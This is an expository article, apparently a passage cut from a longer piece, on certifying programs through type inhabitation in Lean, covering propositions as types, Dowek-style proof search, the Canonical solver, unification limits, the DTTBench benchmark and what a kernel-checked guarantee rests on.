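# Certifying AI-Generated Programs by Type Inhabitation Search, and the Limits Set by Undecidability

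## Programs, specifications and types

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do, and program verification means proving that a program meets its specification. Much of this work uses proof assistants, which are programs for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checking every step mechanically. The widely used proof assistants Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Agda each use a dependent type theory as their formal language, so programs, statements about programs, and proofs of those statements can all be written in the same notation. A specification can be a type, and an expression of that type is then a program together with a proof that the program meets the specification.

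Type inhabitation is the problem of finding an expression of a given type, or of deciding whether one exists. Norman and Avigad (2025), in *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean*, present a solver called Canonical that takes a type and returns expressions of that type, so the same search can write a program or prove a theorem. The problem is of practical interest for code written by language models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, a benchmark of verified programming tasks, point out that such code can pass its unit tests and still contain an off-by-one error or a wrong state update.

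If a machine returns only terms (expressions) of a type that states the specification, every returned program is correct relative to that specification, provided that the software checking the terms makes no mistakes. *Program Testing and Constructive Validity* (Dybjer, 2009) lists reasons to test a program even when it has a correctness proof: the specification may be wrong, the mathematical model of the program may be wrong, a proof by hand may contain an error, and a mechanical proof may come from a faulty proof assistant. Mechanical checking addresses errors in proofs by hand, but the other sources of failure remain.

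### Terms and types

Every term t of a type theory has a type T, written t : T. The term 5 has the type Nat of natural numbers. If A and B are types, A → B is the type of functions from A to B, so the function that adds 5 to its argument, which Lean writes as `fun x => x + 5`, has type Nat → Nat. Terms also compute; for example, the identity function applied to 1 reduces to 1. Two terms that reduce to the same value are definitionally equal, which means the checker treats them as the same without requiring a proof.

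A dependent type is a type that mentions values. The standard example, which Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* also uses, is Vector α n, the type of vectors of length n with elements of type α. A function that joins two vectors then has the type

Vector α n → Vector α m → Vector α (m + n)

and this type is already a modest specification, since it forces the length of the output to be the sum of the lengths of the inputs. Norman and Avigad gave Canonical a signature of this kind, with a time limit of one second, and Canonical returned the usual function for appending one vector to another. The type constrains only the length, though. A function that joins the two vectors and then reverses the result has the same type.

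Two constructions make dependent types useful for specifications. A dependent function type, (x : A) → B x, contains functions whose output type varies with the input. A dependent pair type contains pairs in which the type of the second component varies with the value of the first. Together they can express "for every input there is an output such that...", which is the form of most specifications.

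### Propositions as types

The condition after "such that" is a proposition, and a type theory needs a way to treat propositions as types. The Curry–Howard correspondence, also called propositions as types, identifies a proposition with the type of its proofs, so to prove p is to construct a term t : p. A proof of "A implies B" is a function from proofs of A to proofs of B. For example, the function `fun hp hq => hp` proves p → q → p because it takes a proof of p and a proof of q and returns the proof of p. With ordinary data types in place of p and q, the same expression is a function that returns its first argument and ignores its second.

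Nordström, Petersson and Smith, in *Martin-Löf’s Type Theory*, go through the other logical connectives in the same way:

- A proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A first and a proof of B second.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, with a tag that records which.
- A proof of "for all x in A, P(x)" is a function that turns each element a of A into a proof of P(a).
- A proof of "there exists x in A such that P(x)" is a pair of an element a and a proof of P(a).
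- A proof of "not A" is a function from proofs of A to the empty type.

An equation between a and b is also a type, and it has an element exactly when a and b are equal.

Wadler's survey *Propositions as Types* traces the idea to Haskell Curry and William Howard. Curry noticed in 1934 that function types match implications. In 1969 Howard extended the match to "and" and "or" and proposed new types, now called dependent types, to match "for all" and "there exists". The application to programming is clearest in Per Martin-Löf's *Constructive Mathematics and Computer Programming*, which gives the statement a ∈ A three readings: a is an object of type A, a proof of the proposition A, or a program for the task A.

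Nordström and colleagues compress the connection into one formula. Let P(x, y) mean that y is an acceptable output for the input x. A constructive proof of

(∀x ∈ A)(∃y ∈ B) P(x, y)

is a function that takes any a in A and produces some b in B such that P(a, b) holds. The proof therefore contains a program that meets the specification. In Martin-Löf's theory every well-typed program also terminates, so the program gives an answer on every input. There is a cost to this. As Wadler explains, a typed lambda calculus in which every program halts cannot define every computable function.

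The word "constructive" matters because classical logic allows a proof that an output exists without any method for finding it, usually through the law of excluded middle, the principle that every proposition is either true or false. Martin-Löf objected on practical grounds that unrestricted use of this law leads to programs that nobody knows how to execute.

Current proof assistants do not apply the principle in its pure form. According to Paulson (2023), in *Propositions as types*, all the main ones keep propositions and types apart, and the pure form proved unworkable for actual proofs in the earliest days of AUTOMATH, the proof-checking system that N. G. de Bruijn began in 1967. In Lean, propositions belong to a universe (a type whose elements are types) called Prop, and data types such as Nat belong to other universes. A proof is still a term, and Lean checks the proof by checking the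 term's type, as Lean's textbook explains. But under the special rules for Prop in Lean's reference manual, any two proofs of the same proposition are interchangeable, the compiler removes proofs from the code that runs, and, with narrow exceptions, a program cannot extract data from a proof.

Under these rules, a running program cannot extract the number m from a Lean proof that "there exists an m such that...", because that statement is a proposition. A programmer who wants the number has to write the specification with a different type.

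### The maximum of two numbers

Lean's usual type for this purpose is the subtype { m : Nat // P m }, whose elements are pairs of a number m and a proof of P m. The type of even numbers, for example, is { n : Nat // n % 2 = 0 }. The maximum of two numbers a and b can be represented the same way, as a number m paired with proofs that m is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. In the Lean code below, the specification is between the colon and `:=`, and everything after `:=` is a term that inhabits it.

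```
def maximum (a b : Nat) :
    { m : Nat // a ≤ m ∧ b ≤ m ∧ (m = a ∨ m = b) } :=
  if h : a ≤ b then
    ⟨b, h, Nat.le_refl b, Or.inr rfl⟩
  else
    ⟨a, Nat.le_refl a, Nat.le_of_lt (Nat.not_le.mp h), Or.inl rfl⟩
```

The program compares a with b. If a ≤ b, it returns b, and the other entries in the angle brackets are proofs. The comparison supplies h, a proof that a ≤ b, and `Nat.le_refl b` proves b ≤ b. The last requirement is "b = a or b = b". `Or.inr rfl` proves the right-hand side by reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Otherwise, the program returns a, and h is a proof that a ≤ b is false. The library lemmas use h to derive b < a and then b ≤ a. `Or.inl rfl` proves the left-hand side, a = a.

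Compilation removes the specification's inequalities and their proofs, leaving only "if a ≤ b, return b, otherwise return a". Lean's reference manual states that compiled code represents an element of a subtype exactly as it represents the bare value, so `maximum 3 5` yields an ordinary 5. The proofs are checked before the program runs and add nothing to its running time.

For any given a and b only one number satisfies the specification, so every inhabitant of this type computes the same function, but the programs can differ. One could test b ≤ a first, and another could return a + (b − a), which works because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues observe that bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy the usual specification of sorting. Other types have inhabitants that compute different functions. When Norman and Avigad used Canonical to search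 for maps from an arbitrary group to itself that preserve multiplication, the results included both the map that leaves every element unchanged and the map that sends every element to the identity. A specification can also be too weak. Without the requirement that m equal a or b, a + b would count as a maximum.

### Synthesis, proof search and checking

The type of `maximum` attaches a proof to each output. It is often more convenient to have a plain function and one proof about it. For a function f of type Nat → Nat → Nat, define

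Spec f := ∀ a b, a ≤ f a b ∧ b ≤ f a b ∧ (f a b = a ∨ f a b = b)

Getting from one form to the other is mechanical. Taking the number out of each output of `maximum` gives f, and taking the proof out of each output gives a proof of Spec f. Martin-Löf's paper works through this step in general, as its one extended example. The example is a term of the type

(Πx ∈ A)(Σy ∈ B) C(x, y) → (Σf ∈ (Πx ∈ A)B)(Πx ∈ A) C(x, f(x))

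where Π forms dependent function types and Σ forms dependent pair types. As a proposition, this is the axiom of choice. As a program, it takes a function whose outputs come with proofs and splits it into a function and a proof.

Once program and proof are separate, a machine can face any of three tasks, depending on what it already has.

| Task | Given | Wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Spec | a pair (f, q) such that q : Spec f |
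| Proof search | Spec and a program p | a term q such that q : Spec p |
| Checking | Spec, p and q | an answer to whether q : Spec p |

Synthesis is inhabitation of the type { f // Spec f }. Canonical performs synthesis when its input is a specification, and Zhao and colleagues set language models the same task. The model receives an English description, a formal specification and a function signature, and must produce an implementation and the proof material. A verifier then accepts or rejects the result.

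Proof search starts from an existing program p, perhaps written by an AI model, and looks for an inhabitant of the type Spec p. Suppose the model's program for the maximum is a + (b − a). The proof splits into cases: if a ≤ b, the expression equals b, and otherwise b − a is zero and the expression equals a. If the model had instead swapped the two branches of the comparison, its program would return the smaller number. For a = 1 and b = 2 the specification would then require 2 ≤ 1, so Spec p would have no proof. Synthesis from the same specification would still succeed. A failed proof search is hard to interpret because the program may be wrong or the prover may have needed more time. A proof of "not Spec p" would show that the program is wrong, and in this case one counterexample is enough.

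Checking a term against a type involves no search. *Implementing Dependent Type Theory Inhabitation and Unification* (Norman and Avigad, 2026) presents a checker for a small dependent type theory as a short recursive function. The checker applies the term to fresh variables that stand for arbitrary inputs and reduces the result until a function symbol is at the front. It then checks that each argument of that symbol has the expected type. Finally, it works out the type of the whole expression and compares it, by computation, with the required type. Lean's own checker handles a richer language, but the same idea applies to a piece of `maximum`. In `Or.inr rfl`, the front symbol `Or.inr` takes a proof of the right-hand side, b = b, and `rfl` is such a proof. The resulting type is "b = a or b = b", as required.

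All three tasks take Spec as given. Neither a solver nor a checker can determine from the formula alone whether Spec expresses what the user wanted.

### Soundness, completeness and decidability

A solver for synthesis or proof search is sound if every term it returns has the requested type, and complete if it eventually finds such a term whenever one exists. Norman and Avigad describe their 2026 solver, Canonical-min, as both sound and complete. Completeness sets no time limit, so it leaves open how long a search takes and how large a program it can reach.

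The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that users have to trust, because it checks finished terms against their types. A kernel is sound if it accepts no proof of a false statement. Certifying a program means producing a term that the kernel accepts at the type stating the specification. For the user of a certified program, the kernel's soundness matters much more than the solver's. If a solver or a language model produces a term of the wrong type, a sound kernel rejects it and only some computing time is lost. An unsound kernel can let a wrong program be certified.

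A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts on every "yes" case but may run forever on a "no" case. The yes-or-no version of synthesis is whether a suitable pair (f, q) exists, and that of proof search is whether a proof of Spec p exists. Wherever checking is decidable, both problems are at least semi-decidable, because an algorithm can list all terms in order of length and check each one. It eventually reaches a suitable term if one exists, but otherwise runs forever, as it does for the program that returns the smaller number. Neither problem is decidable for dependent type theory in general, since types can encode arbitrary mathematical theorems, though both can become decidable in languages that are restricted enough.

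Whether checking is decidable depends on the type theory. Nordström and colleagues note that in Martin-Löf's 1979 version, a strong rule about equality made definitional equality undecidable, and a checker has to test for it constantly. The later version they present stores more type information in its terms, which makes it possible to implement a type checker. The Lean textbook says only that Lean "does its best" to recognise terms that are definitionally equal. When Lean misses such an equality, it may reject a correct term, which means more work for whoever wrote the proof but doesn't let a wrong program through.

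## How a solver searches for a term of a given type

Checking every term in order of length eventually finds one of the given type if it exists, but this is impractical because almost all terms have the wrong type. A usable solver builds a term from the outside in and abandons it as soon as the types of its parts conflict. *A Complete Proof Synthesis Method for the Cube of Type Systems* (Dowek, 1993) describes a method of this kind for eight related type theories. The strongest of these is the Calculus of Constructions, from which the type theories of Rocq and Lean descend. Canonical and its short version, Canonical-min (185 lines of Lean), follow Dowek's approach.

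Automatic provers for higher-order logic, which allows statements about all functions and all properties, had used resolution to search for a proof and unification to find any particular term the proof needed. Unification finds values for unknowns that make two terms equal. In type theory a proof is itself a term, so Dowek could replace the two procedures with one that searches for programs, proofs and types.

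### Refining one hole at a time

The search considers only terms in normal form, which means that no function call is left to compute and every function has all its arguments. Such a term has the shape

λ x₁ … xₙ. f A₁ … Aₚ

where the x's are inputs, f is the head symbol, and the A's are arguments in normal form. The head symbol can be any constant, lemma or variable in scope. In Dowek's theories every term is definitionally equal to one in normal form, so leaving out the others loses no program. It also spares the solver from trying (λ y. y) x as well as x.

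The required type fixes the number of inputs, so the solver only has to choose the head symbol. It starts with a single metavariable, a hole that stands for the whole term. A refinement chooses a head symbol for one hole and creates new holes for the arguments of that symbol. Norman and Avigad illustrate the process with this sequence, in which question marks indicate holes:

```
?A
f ?B ?C
f ?B (g (λ x y. ?D))
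f a (g (λ x y. ?D))
f a (g (λ x y. x))
```

Here g's argument must be a function of two inputs, so the solver writes λ x y at once and leaves a hole only for the body.

Each refinement also creates constraints. Suppose a hole must have type T, and the solver tries a head symbol f of type (a₁ : Z₁) → … → (aₚ : Zₚ) → H. A typing constraint requires each new hole ?Aᵢ to have type Zᵢ, with the earlier holes substituted for a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁. One equational constraint requires H, with the new holes substituted for a₁, …, aₚ, to be definitionally equal to T.

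In an example from Dowek, the goal is Eq a b. The context contains u : R a b, v : R b a and an antisymmetry axiom:

antisym : (x : T) → (y : T) → R x y → R y x → Eq x y

If the solver tries u as the head, the equational constraint is R a b = Eq a b. The two sides start with different symbols, and no later choice can change that, so the solver drops u. If it tries antisym, the partial term is antisym ?x ?y ?p ?q, with the constraint Eq ?x ?y = Eq a b. Both sides start with Eq, so the constraint splits into ?x = a and ?y = b. The other two holes, ?p and ?q, must then have the types R a b and R b a, so the solver fills them with u and v to get the finished term antisym a b u v.

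When a constraint fails, the solver backtracks by undoing its latest choice of head symbol and trying the next one. It never has to reconsider which hole it chose to work on, because the order in which it fills the holes doesn't affect which finished terms it can reach.

Dowek proved that the procedure is sound and complete. The completeness proof starts from any normal-form term t of the goal type. The solver tries every symbol in scope for the first hole, so it eventually tries the head symbol of t. The arguments of t then solve the new holes and are smaller than t, so repeating this step leads to t after finitely many refinements. The proof relied on an auxiliary type theory in which every computation ends, a property that was partly conjecture at the time.

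### Substitutions that have to wait

Checking a constraint usually takes some computation, and a hole can block it. Norman and Avigad give the equation

(λ x. f ?X) a = b

To apply the function on the left, a solver has to replace x with a in the function's body. It cannot yet do so inside ?X, because ?X may contain x. But the left side will start with f whatever ?X is, and the right side is b, so no value of ?X can make the equation true. A solver that doesn't detect this will waste time trying values of ?X.

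Munoz (1999), in *Proof-term Synthesis on Dependent-type Systems via Explicit Substitutions*, adapted Dowek's method to a calculus in which a postponed substitution is part of the term. The expression "?X with a in place of x" is then a term like any other, and a replaces x once ?X has a value. This also allows a type checker to check an unfinished term after every step. Coq at that time stored an unfinished proof as a separate tree and type-checked only the complete term, so an error in a proof-building procedure was found only once the proof was complete.

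Canonical uses explicit substitutions throughout, storing every term as an expression with a list of what its variables stand for. Applying a function adds its arguments to the list and copies nothing, so the step takes the same time for large and small terms. For any expression, the solver can then either find the head symbol or identify the hole that blocks the computation. When neither side of an equation is blocked, the solver compares their head symbols. If the symbols differ, the equation is violated. If they match, the solver splits the equation into equations between the arguments. A blocked equation waits until the solver refines the hole that blocks it. Norman and Avigad consider Dowek's original method impractical to implement because, without explicit substitutions, it cannot fully simplify constraints that contain holes.

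### The append function, step by step

Canonical's synthesis of the append function shows how these parts work together. Vectors have two constructors:

```
vnil  : Vec α 0
vcons : α → {k : Nat} → Vec α k → Vec α (k + 1)
```

The braces mark an argument that Lean usually works out by itself. The goal is a term of type

Vec α n → Vec α m → Vec α (m + n)

Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so m + 0 computes to m, and m + (k + 1) computes to (m + k) + 1. The equation 0 + n = n is also true, but proving it for a variable n requires induction because it does not hold by computation alone.

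Canonical expresses recursion through a recursor, a function that Lean generates for every inductive type. With the element type α left out, the recursor for vectors has this type:

```
Vec.rec :
  (P : (k : Nat) → Vec α k → Type) →
  P 0 vnil →
  ((x : α) → (k : Nat) → (xs : Vec α k) →
      P k xs → P (k + 1) (vcons x xs)) →
  (k : Nat) → (t : Vec α k) → P k t
```

P is the induction predicate, which Lean calls the motive, and it gives the type of the result for a vector t of length k. The next two arguments are the result for the empty vector and a function that turns the result for a tail xs into the result for the longer vector. The last two are the length and the vector to recurse over.

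The goal has two inputs, so the term begins with λ v w, where v has length n and w has length m. The body is a hole of type Vec α (m + n). Neither v nor w fits, since their lengths are n and m. The constructor vnil produces length 0 and vcons produces a length of the form k + 1, and m + n computes to neither of these while n is a variable. Vec.rec survives, because its result type still contains holes. (So does the recursor for natural numbers, which opens a separate branch.) The partial term and its constraint are now

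```
λ v w. Vec.rec ?P ?N ?C ?k ?t
?P ?k ?t = Vec α (m + n)
```

The right side of the equation starts with Vec, so the predicate must produce a vector type. The solver sets ?P to λ k t. Vec α ?L, where ?L is an unknown length that may mention k. With ?k in place of k, ?L must equal m + n, so ?L is either k itself or an addition. In an addition, the left summand must equal m and the right must equal n after the same substitution. The solver can write each summand as either the fixed number or k, which gives four predicates in addition to the one where ?L is k, for a total of five.

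| Result type for a vector of length k | Length to recurse over | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Vec α k | m + n | ?t must be a vector of length m + n, which is the original goal |
| Vec α (m + n) | any | ?N must be a vector of length m + n, which is the original goal |
| Vec α (k + k) | both m and n | contradiction, since m and n are different variables |
| Vec α (k + n) | m | ?N must have length 0 + n, and v has length n |
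| Vec α (m + k) | n | all remaining holes have short solutions |

Only k + k violates a constraint outright. With Vec α k or Vec α (m + n), the solver could apply the recursor endlessly. With Vec α (k + n), v does not have the required type because 0 + n does not compute to n, and a solution would need another recursion inside the first.

The predicate Vec α (m + k) forces ?k to be n, and v is the vector of that length, so ?t becomes v. The hole ?N has the required type Vec α (m + 0), which computes to Vec α m, so w fits. The hole ?C takes four inputs: an element x, a length k, a tail xs, and the result for the tail, ih, of type Vec α (m + k). Its own result must have length m + (k + 1), which computes to (m + k) + 1. The constructor vcons fits if its tail has length m + k. In scope, ih is the only vector of that length and x is the only element. The finished term is

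```
λ v w. Vec.rec (λ k t. Vec α (m + k)) w
         (λ x k xs ih. vcons x ih) n v
```

Canonical printed this term, apart from the variable names and the length n, which Lean leaves implicit. When applied to [1, 2] and [3], the term puts 1 and 2 in front of [3].

When Norman and Avigad changed the result type to Vec α (n + m), Canonical returned a function that appends the vectors in the reverse order. In the trace, the rules for addition make the recursion run over w, the vector of length m, and v becomes the result for the empty case. Although m + n and n + m are always equal as numbers, a user who writes one instead of the other gets a different program.

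### The order of search

A term usually has several open holes, and the order in which the solver fills them greatly affects the size of the search. In an example of Dowek's, an axiom u proves P n, and the task is to find a number x with a proof of P x. There are two holes, ?x : Nat and ?y : P ?x. If the solver fills ?y with u, the types force ?x to be n. If it starts with ?x, it tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, failing to prove P for each number until it reaches n. In a dependent type theory, the types of later arguments can mention earlier arguments, so filling a later hole often determines an earlier one. Both Dowek's method and Canonical therefore prefer later holes, which is possible only because they can work on a hole whose type still contains other holes.

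Rigid equations take precedence over this rule. An equation is rigid if at least one side is not blocked by a hole, as in ?P ?k ?t = Vec α (m + n). Few head symbols can satisfy such an equation, often only one or none. The solver therefore turns to that hole immediately, and either has only one choice or finds out early that the branch has no solution. Norman and Avigad compare this to unit propagation in SAT solvers, where a program looking for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula sets a variable as soon as only one value is left for it. If no hole has a rigid equation, Canonical looks for a hole that probably has no valid refinement, judging by similar holes earlier in the run.

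The solver also needs a rule for abandoning a branch, or it could follow the endless recursions in the append example forever. Canonical uses iterative deepening. It searches every branch up to a limit, and if it finds no term, it raises the limit and starts again. Simple versions limit the depth of the search tree, but Canonical limits what Norman and Avigad call entropy, an estimate of how hard a partial term will be to complete.

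Entropy is a product with one factor for every hole, filled or open. For a filled hole, the factor is the number of refinements that were possible there. If there were b possible refinements, each can get only 1/b of the computing time. A forced move has a factor of 1, so the search can follow a long chain of them deep into the tree without raising the entropy, while a few choices among many refinements quickly reach the limit.

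For an open hole, the factor is an estimate of how many refinements the solver will need to fill it, based on similar holes Canonical has encountered earlier. If such holes acquire a rigid equation with probability p and otherwise take r refinements on average, the factor is p + (1 − p)r, up to a maximum of 1,000. Canonical also penalises choices that have rarely led to a completed subterm.

Canonical-min assigns a fixed number to each open hole, 1 if the hole has a rigid equation and 5 otherwise, and multiplies these numbers to get its estimate. Its limit starts at 1,000 and triples every round. Suppose a partial term results from choices among 2, 4 and 5 head symbols, ignoring a separate limit on term size. The choices multiply to 40, so the estimate can be at most 1,000 / 40 = 25. With two ordinary open holes, the estimate is 5 × 5 = 25, so the search continues. With three, it is 125,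 so the solver backtracks. The second round raises the maximum to 3,000 / 40 = 75, which is still too low for three holes, and the third raises it to 9,000 / 40 = 225, which is enough.

Each restart repeats all the earlier work. To limit this repetition, Canonical chooses its search limits so that each round visits about twice as many nodes as the one before. All the earlier rounds together then visit about as many nodes as the last. A smaller increase would repeat more work, while a larger one could make the solver search more than it needs to find the term.

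### A type checker that searches

The core of Canonical-min is the short recursive type checker that Norman and Avigad present for complete terms. The same code also handles terms with holes, without a separate unification procedure. When the checker needs the head symbol of a hole, it saves the rest of that check as a constraint on the hole and moves on to other parts of the term. Once the search gives the hole a head symbol, the saved check resumes and either fails, finishes, or stops at another hole.

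The solver finds the candidates for a hole in the same way. It tries each symbol in scope, creates holes for the symbol's arguments, and resumes the checks that were waiting. Every symbol that causes no failure is a candidate. The search code contains no typing rules of its own, so Norman and Avigad expect the technique to work for other languages too. They note that it would yield a SAT solver if Boolean formulas took the place of types.

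Canonical-min should be sound because it returns a term only when no holes are left, and by then the type checker has completed every check, including those it had postponed. It should also be complete, because it tries every possible head symbol for every hole and keeps raising its limits. Norman and Avigad have not formally proved either property. A proof would require theorems about the type theory, such as the existence of normal forms, and about the solver's own functions and data structures.

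### Why other solvers miss terms

The equations in these searches are unification problems. J. A. Robinson's 1965 algorithm solves them when the unknowns stand only for first-order data, such as numbers or trees built from constructors. In higher-order unification, the unknowns can also be functions, and solutions are no longer unique. The equation ?F a = a has the solutions λ x. x and λ x. a. The equation ?F (f a) = f (?F a) has infinitely many, because ?F can apply f to its input any fixed number of times.

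Gérard Huet showed in 1973 that higher-order unification is undecidable when the unknowns can be functions that take other functions as input. Warren Goldfarb proved in 1981 that it remains undecidable even when the unknowns are functions on plain data. Huet's 1975 procedure enumerates the solutions but may run forever when there are none.

Dependent types complicate equations that have a hole at the head of both sides, such as ?F a = ?G b. In Huet's setting, simple type theory, a solver can leave these equations to the end, because every type is assumed to have an element and so a trivial solution always exists. In dependent type theory, as Dowek points out, a hole may have an empty type, such as the type of proofs of a false proposition, so the solver has to fill these holes as well.

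Most tools solve only a restricted form of higher-order unification. In pattern unification, a fragment that Dale Miller introduced in 1991, a hole may take only distinct local variables as arguments. An equation such as ?F x y = x + y then has the single solution λ x y. x + y, which an algorithm can find quickly.

The restriction rules out some very simple problems. Richter and Böhler (2026), in *From Pattern Unification Towards Pattern Matching Unification*, give the pair of equations

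?F true = 1 and ?F false = 2

Suppose a solver must find a function ?F such that ?F true = 1 and ?F false = 2. A programmer would immediately define ?F by case analysis, but the problem lies outside pattern unification and the extensions that Richter and Böhler discuss, because the arguments of ?F are constants. Equations of this form arise when a user applies an induction principle and leaves the proof assistant to work out the predicate. Richter and Böhler's test case uses a value of type Nat for true and one of type Bool for false, and both Rocq and Lean reject it. Their prototype passes the unsolved equations to a compiler for pattern-matching definitions, which finds the missing function. The prototype does not yet handle recursive definitions.

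Proof assistants often supplement the fragment with heuristics. *A Unification Algorithm for Coq* warns that using many heuristics can make the result and the running time unpredictable.

Twelf (a tool for a type theory called the Logical Framework), sauto for Rocq, and Agsy and Mimer for Agda all search for inhabitants with pattern unification or variants of it. According to Norman and Avigad, these systems cannot synthesise induction predicates in general. The append example shows why. In ?P ?k ?t = Vec α (m + n), the arguments of ?P are themselves holes, and the equation has several solutions. Farka, Komendantskya and Hammond (2018), in *Proof-relevant Horn Clauses for Dependent Type Inference and Term Synthesis*, used another restricted method, translating holes in terms of the Logical Framework into first-order logic programs. They proved the method sound but did not claim completeness.

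Canonical accepts every equation and postpones those it cannot yet decide. Its ordinary search then fills the holes one head symbol at a time, rejecting a wrong choice as soon as an equation rules it out. The search can still find a solution if one exists, even though unification is undecidable.

### DTTBench

Norman and Avigad built a benchmark, DTTBench, to compare Canonical-min with the pattern-based solvers. Its 31 problems are theorems about common notions such as equality, inequality and sets, adapted from Lean's standard library and from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Each proof had to contain a function that uses its input, and the proof could rely on no computation beyond applying functions to arguments. Every solver had 60 seconds per problem.

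| Topic | Problems | Canonical-min | Twelf | sauto | Mimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inequality | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Logic | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Relations | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 31 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

In most of the failed cases, the other solvers stopped before the time limit. The intended term was outside their search space, so more time would not have helped.

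A version of Cantor's theorem, which only Canonical-min solved, shows what such a term can involve. The theorem concerns a function f that assigns a property to every element of a set A, and states that f always misses some property. The problem assumes the opposite: there is a function g such that, for every property q, the property f (g q) agrees with q on every element x. A further premise is that no proposition equals its own negation. To reach a contradiction, the solver needs a proof of Eq ?P (Not ?P) for some proposition ?P. The assumption about g proves statements of the form Eq (f (g ?q) ?x) (?q ?x). Matching the two gives ?P = f (g ?q) ?x, and then

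?q ?x = Not (f (g ?q) ?x)

This equation is far outside the pattern fragment because ?q takes a hole as its argument and occurs on both sides. The head symbol of ?q has to be Not, followed by f, so refinement sets ?q to λ a. Not (f ?s ?t), where ?s and ?t may use a. Choosing a for both leaves ?x = g ?q, which the solver can satisfy directly. The result, λ a. Not (f a a), is the diagonal set from the textbook proof, and the search found it without any hint.

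The scores are limited evidence of general proving strength. Pattern unification is weak on proofs that contain non-constant functions, and the people who set the selection rule also wrote the winning solver. Norman and Avigad call the differences largely qualitative. The benchmark does show that the missing terms include proofs of elementary facts, such as the transitivity of equality, and that a small complete solver can find them within a minute.

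### Gaps in the completeness of Canonical

Canonical-min could not have found the append function above, because it computes only by applying functions to arguments, and the append term also depends on the rules for addition. Dowek's theorem does not cover this case either, because his eight type theories have no built-in inductive types. Canonical supports inductive types and their computation rules, but in doing so it departs from the complete method in several ways.

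The most important departure concerns recursors. Norman and Avigad discuss the equation

Nat.rec a (λ n h. b) ?t = a

The left side computes to a if ?t is 0 and to b if ?t is a successor. The equation therefore has a solution, and a complete solver must keep it open until ?t has a value. But a recursor can produce a result of any type, so if equations like this one stay open, Nat.rec is a possible head symbol for almost every hole, and the constraints no longer narrow the search. By default, Canonical counts such an equation as violated, which usually works well for proving theorems but misses some terms. Its program synthesis mode keeps these equations open, and Canonical needed that mode to prove, for example, that reversing a list twice gives back the original list.

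Another gap comes from functions that can take a varying number of arguments. In Dowek's example, the premise u : (P : Prop) → I P → P appears to take two arguments, a proposition P and a proof of I P. But if P is A → B, the result is a function, so u can take a proof of A as a third argument and return a proof of B. Dowek's complete method allows any number of extra arguments, which gives a hole infinitely many possible refinements, and it interleaves the resulting searches. His faster variant allows no extra arguments, so in this example it can prove A → B but not B.

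Canonical fixes the number of arguments of every symbol in advance. Its translation wraps a function type in a structure named Pi where Lean would use the type as an ordinary value, with explicit operations for packing and unpacking functions. For some problems, the user has to add Pi to the list of available symbols. Norman and Avigad did this for a proof that a Boolean value other than true is false, in which the induction predicate is an implication.

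Completeness also depends on which symbols the solver receives. Canonical automatically uses the local variables, the constants in the goal and the definitions behind them, and the user can name further lemmas. In an example from *Canonical*, the tactic's page in the Lean package registry Reservoir, the user supplies two lemmas for Cantor's theorem. Unless the user supplies a classical principle such as proof by contradiction, Canonical's proofs are constructive, so it can't find a proof of a theorem that holds only classically.

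Canonical's translation from Lean is incomplete. It omits quotient types, which Lean uses to treat different elements of a type as equal, so Canonical cannot find proofs that depend on their rules. It also drops universe levels. In Lean, each universe is an element of the next, but Canonical has a single universe that contains itself. Girard's paradox shows that a type theory with such a universe has a term of every type, including false propositions. Canonical could therefore return a term that is not valid in Lean. Norman and Avigad have not seen it solve a goal by using the paradox, and Lean's kernel checks the term before accepting it.

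## What the guarantee on a returned program rests on

Nobody has proved Canonical correct, but a user of its programs does not need such a proof. When Canonical finds a term, it offers the term to the user as Lean source code. Lean processes this code like any other and passes the result to its kernel, which checks the whole term against the requested type. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, states the general principle that believing a proof requires trusting only a relatively small program that checks the result of the search. Logicians call this the de Bruijn criterion, after the designer of AUTOMATH.

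The checker needs only the term. A full derivation would name the typing rule behind every step and take up far more space, but according to Lean's reference manual, Lean's terms contain enough information for a checker to reconstruct it. Lean can also export its terms to a file, so a checker that shares no code with Lean can repeat the check.

The kernel would catch a term that Canonical had built from Girard's paradox and returned as, say, a program for the maximum of two numbers. To check the term, Lean has to put back the universe levels that Canonical drops, so that Type has type Type 1, Type 1 has type Type 2, and so on. Somewhere in the term a universe has to be an element of itself, so its level u would have to equal u + 1. No number satisfies this, so Lean rejects the term. *Unique typing*, an online discussion (Carneiro, Hudon and Schönfinkel, 2018), covers a proof that rules out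 such a universe in Lean. Mario Carneiro, whose thesis is the standard account of Lean's type theory, proved that every term has only one type up to definitional equality, which implies that Type 0 can't have the type Type 0.

### Axioms, compiler and runtime

The user of a certified program still has to trust the specification, the kernel, the axioms the proof uses, and the program's compiler and runtime.

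An axiom is a constant with a type but no definition, so the kernel accepts it without proof. Anyone can declare one, and an axiom of type False, the proposition that has no proof, would certify every program. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem. Three of them are standard:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient type.
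- `Classical.choice` provides an element of any type that has one.

If the axiom list for a program contains anything else, the user should find out why. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, also appears in it as an axiom.

The kernel checks a term but not the machine code that the compiler generates from it, and sometimes the compiler cannot generate any. Norman and Avigad had to mark Canonical's append function as "noncomputable" because Lean's code generator could not compile recursors at the time. The kernel had certified a function that Lean could reduce by its computation rules but could not turn into an executable program.

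Compiled Lean programs also depend on the runtime, the support code that allocates memory and reads files for them. The compression library lean-zip, which ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, shows what can go wrong there. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original.

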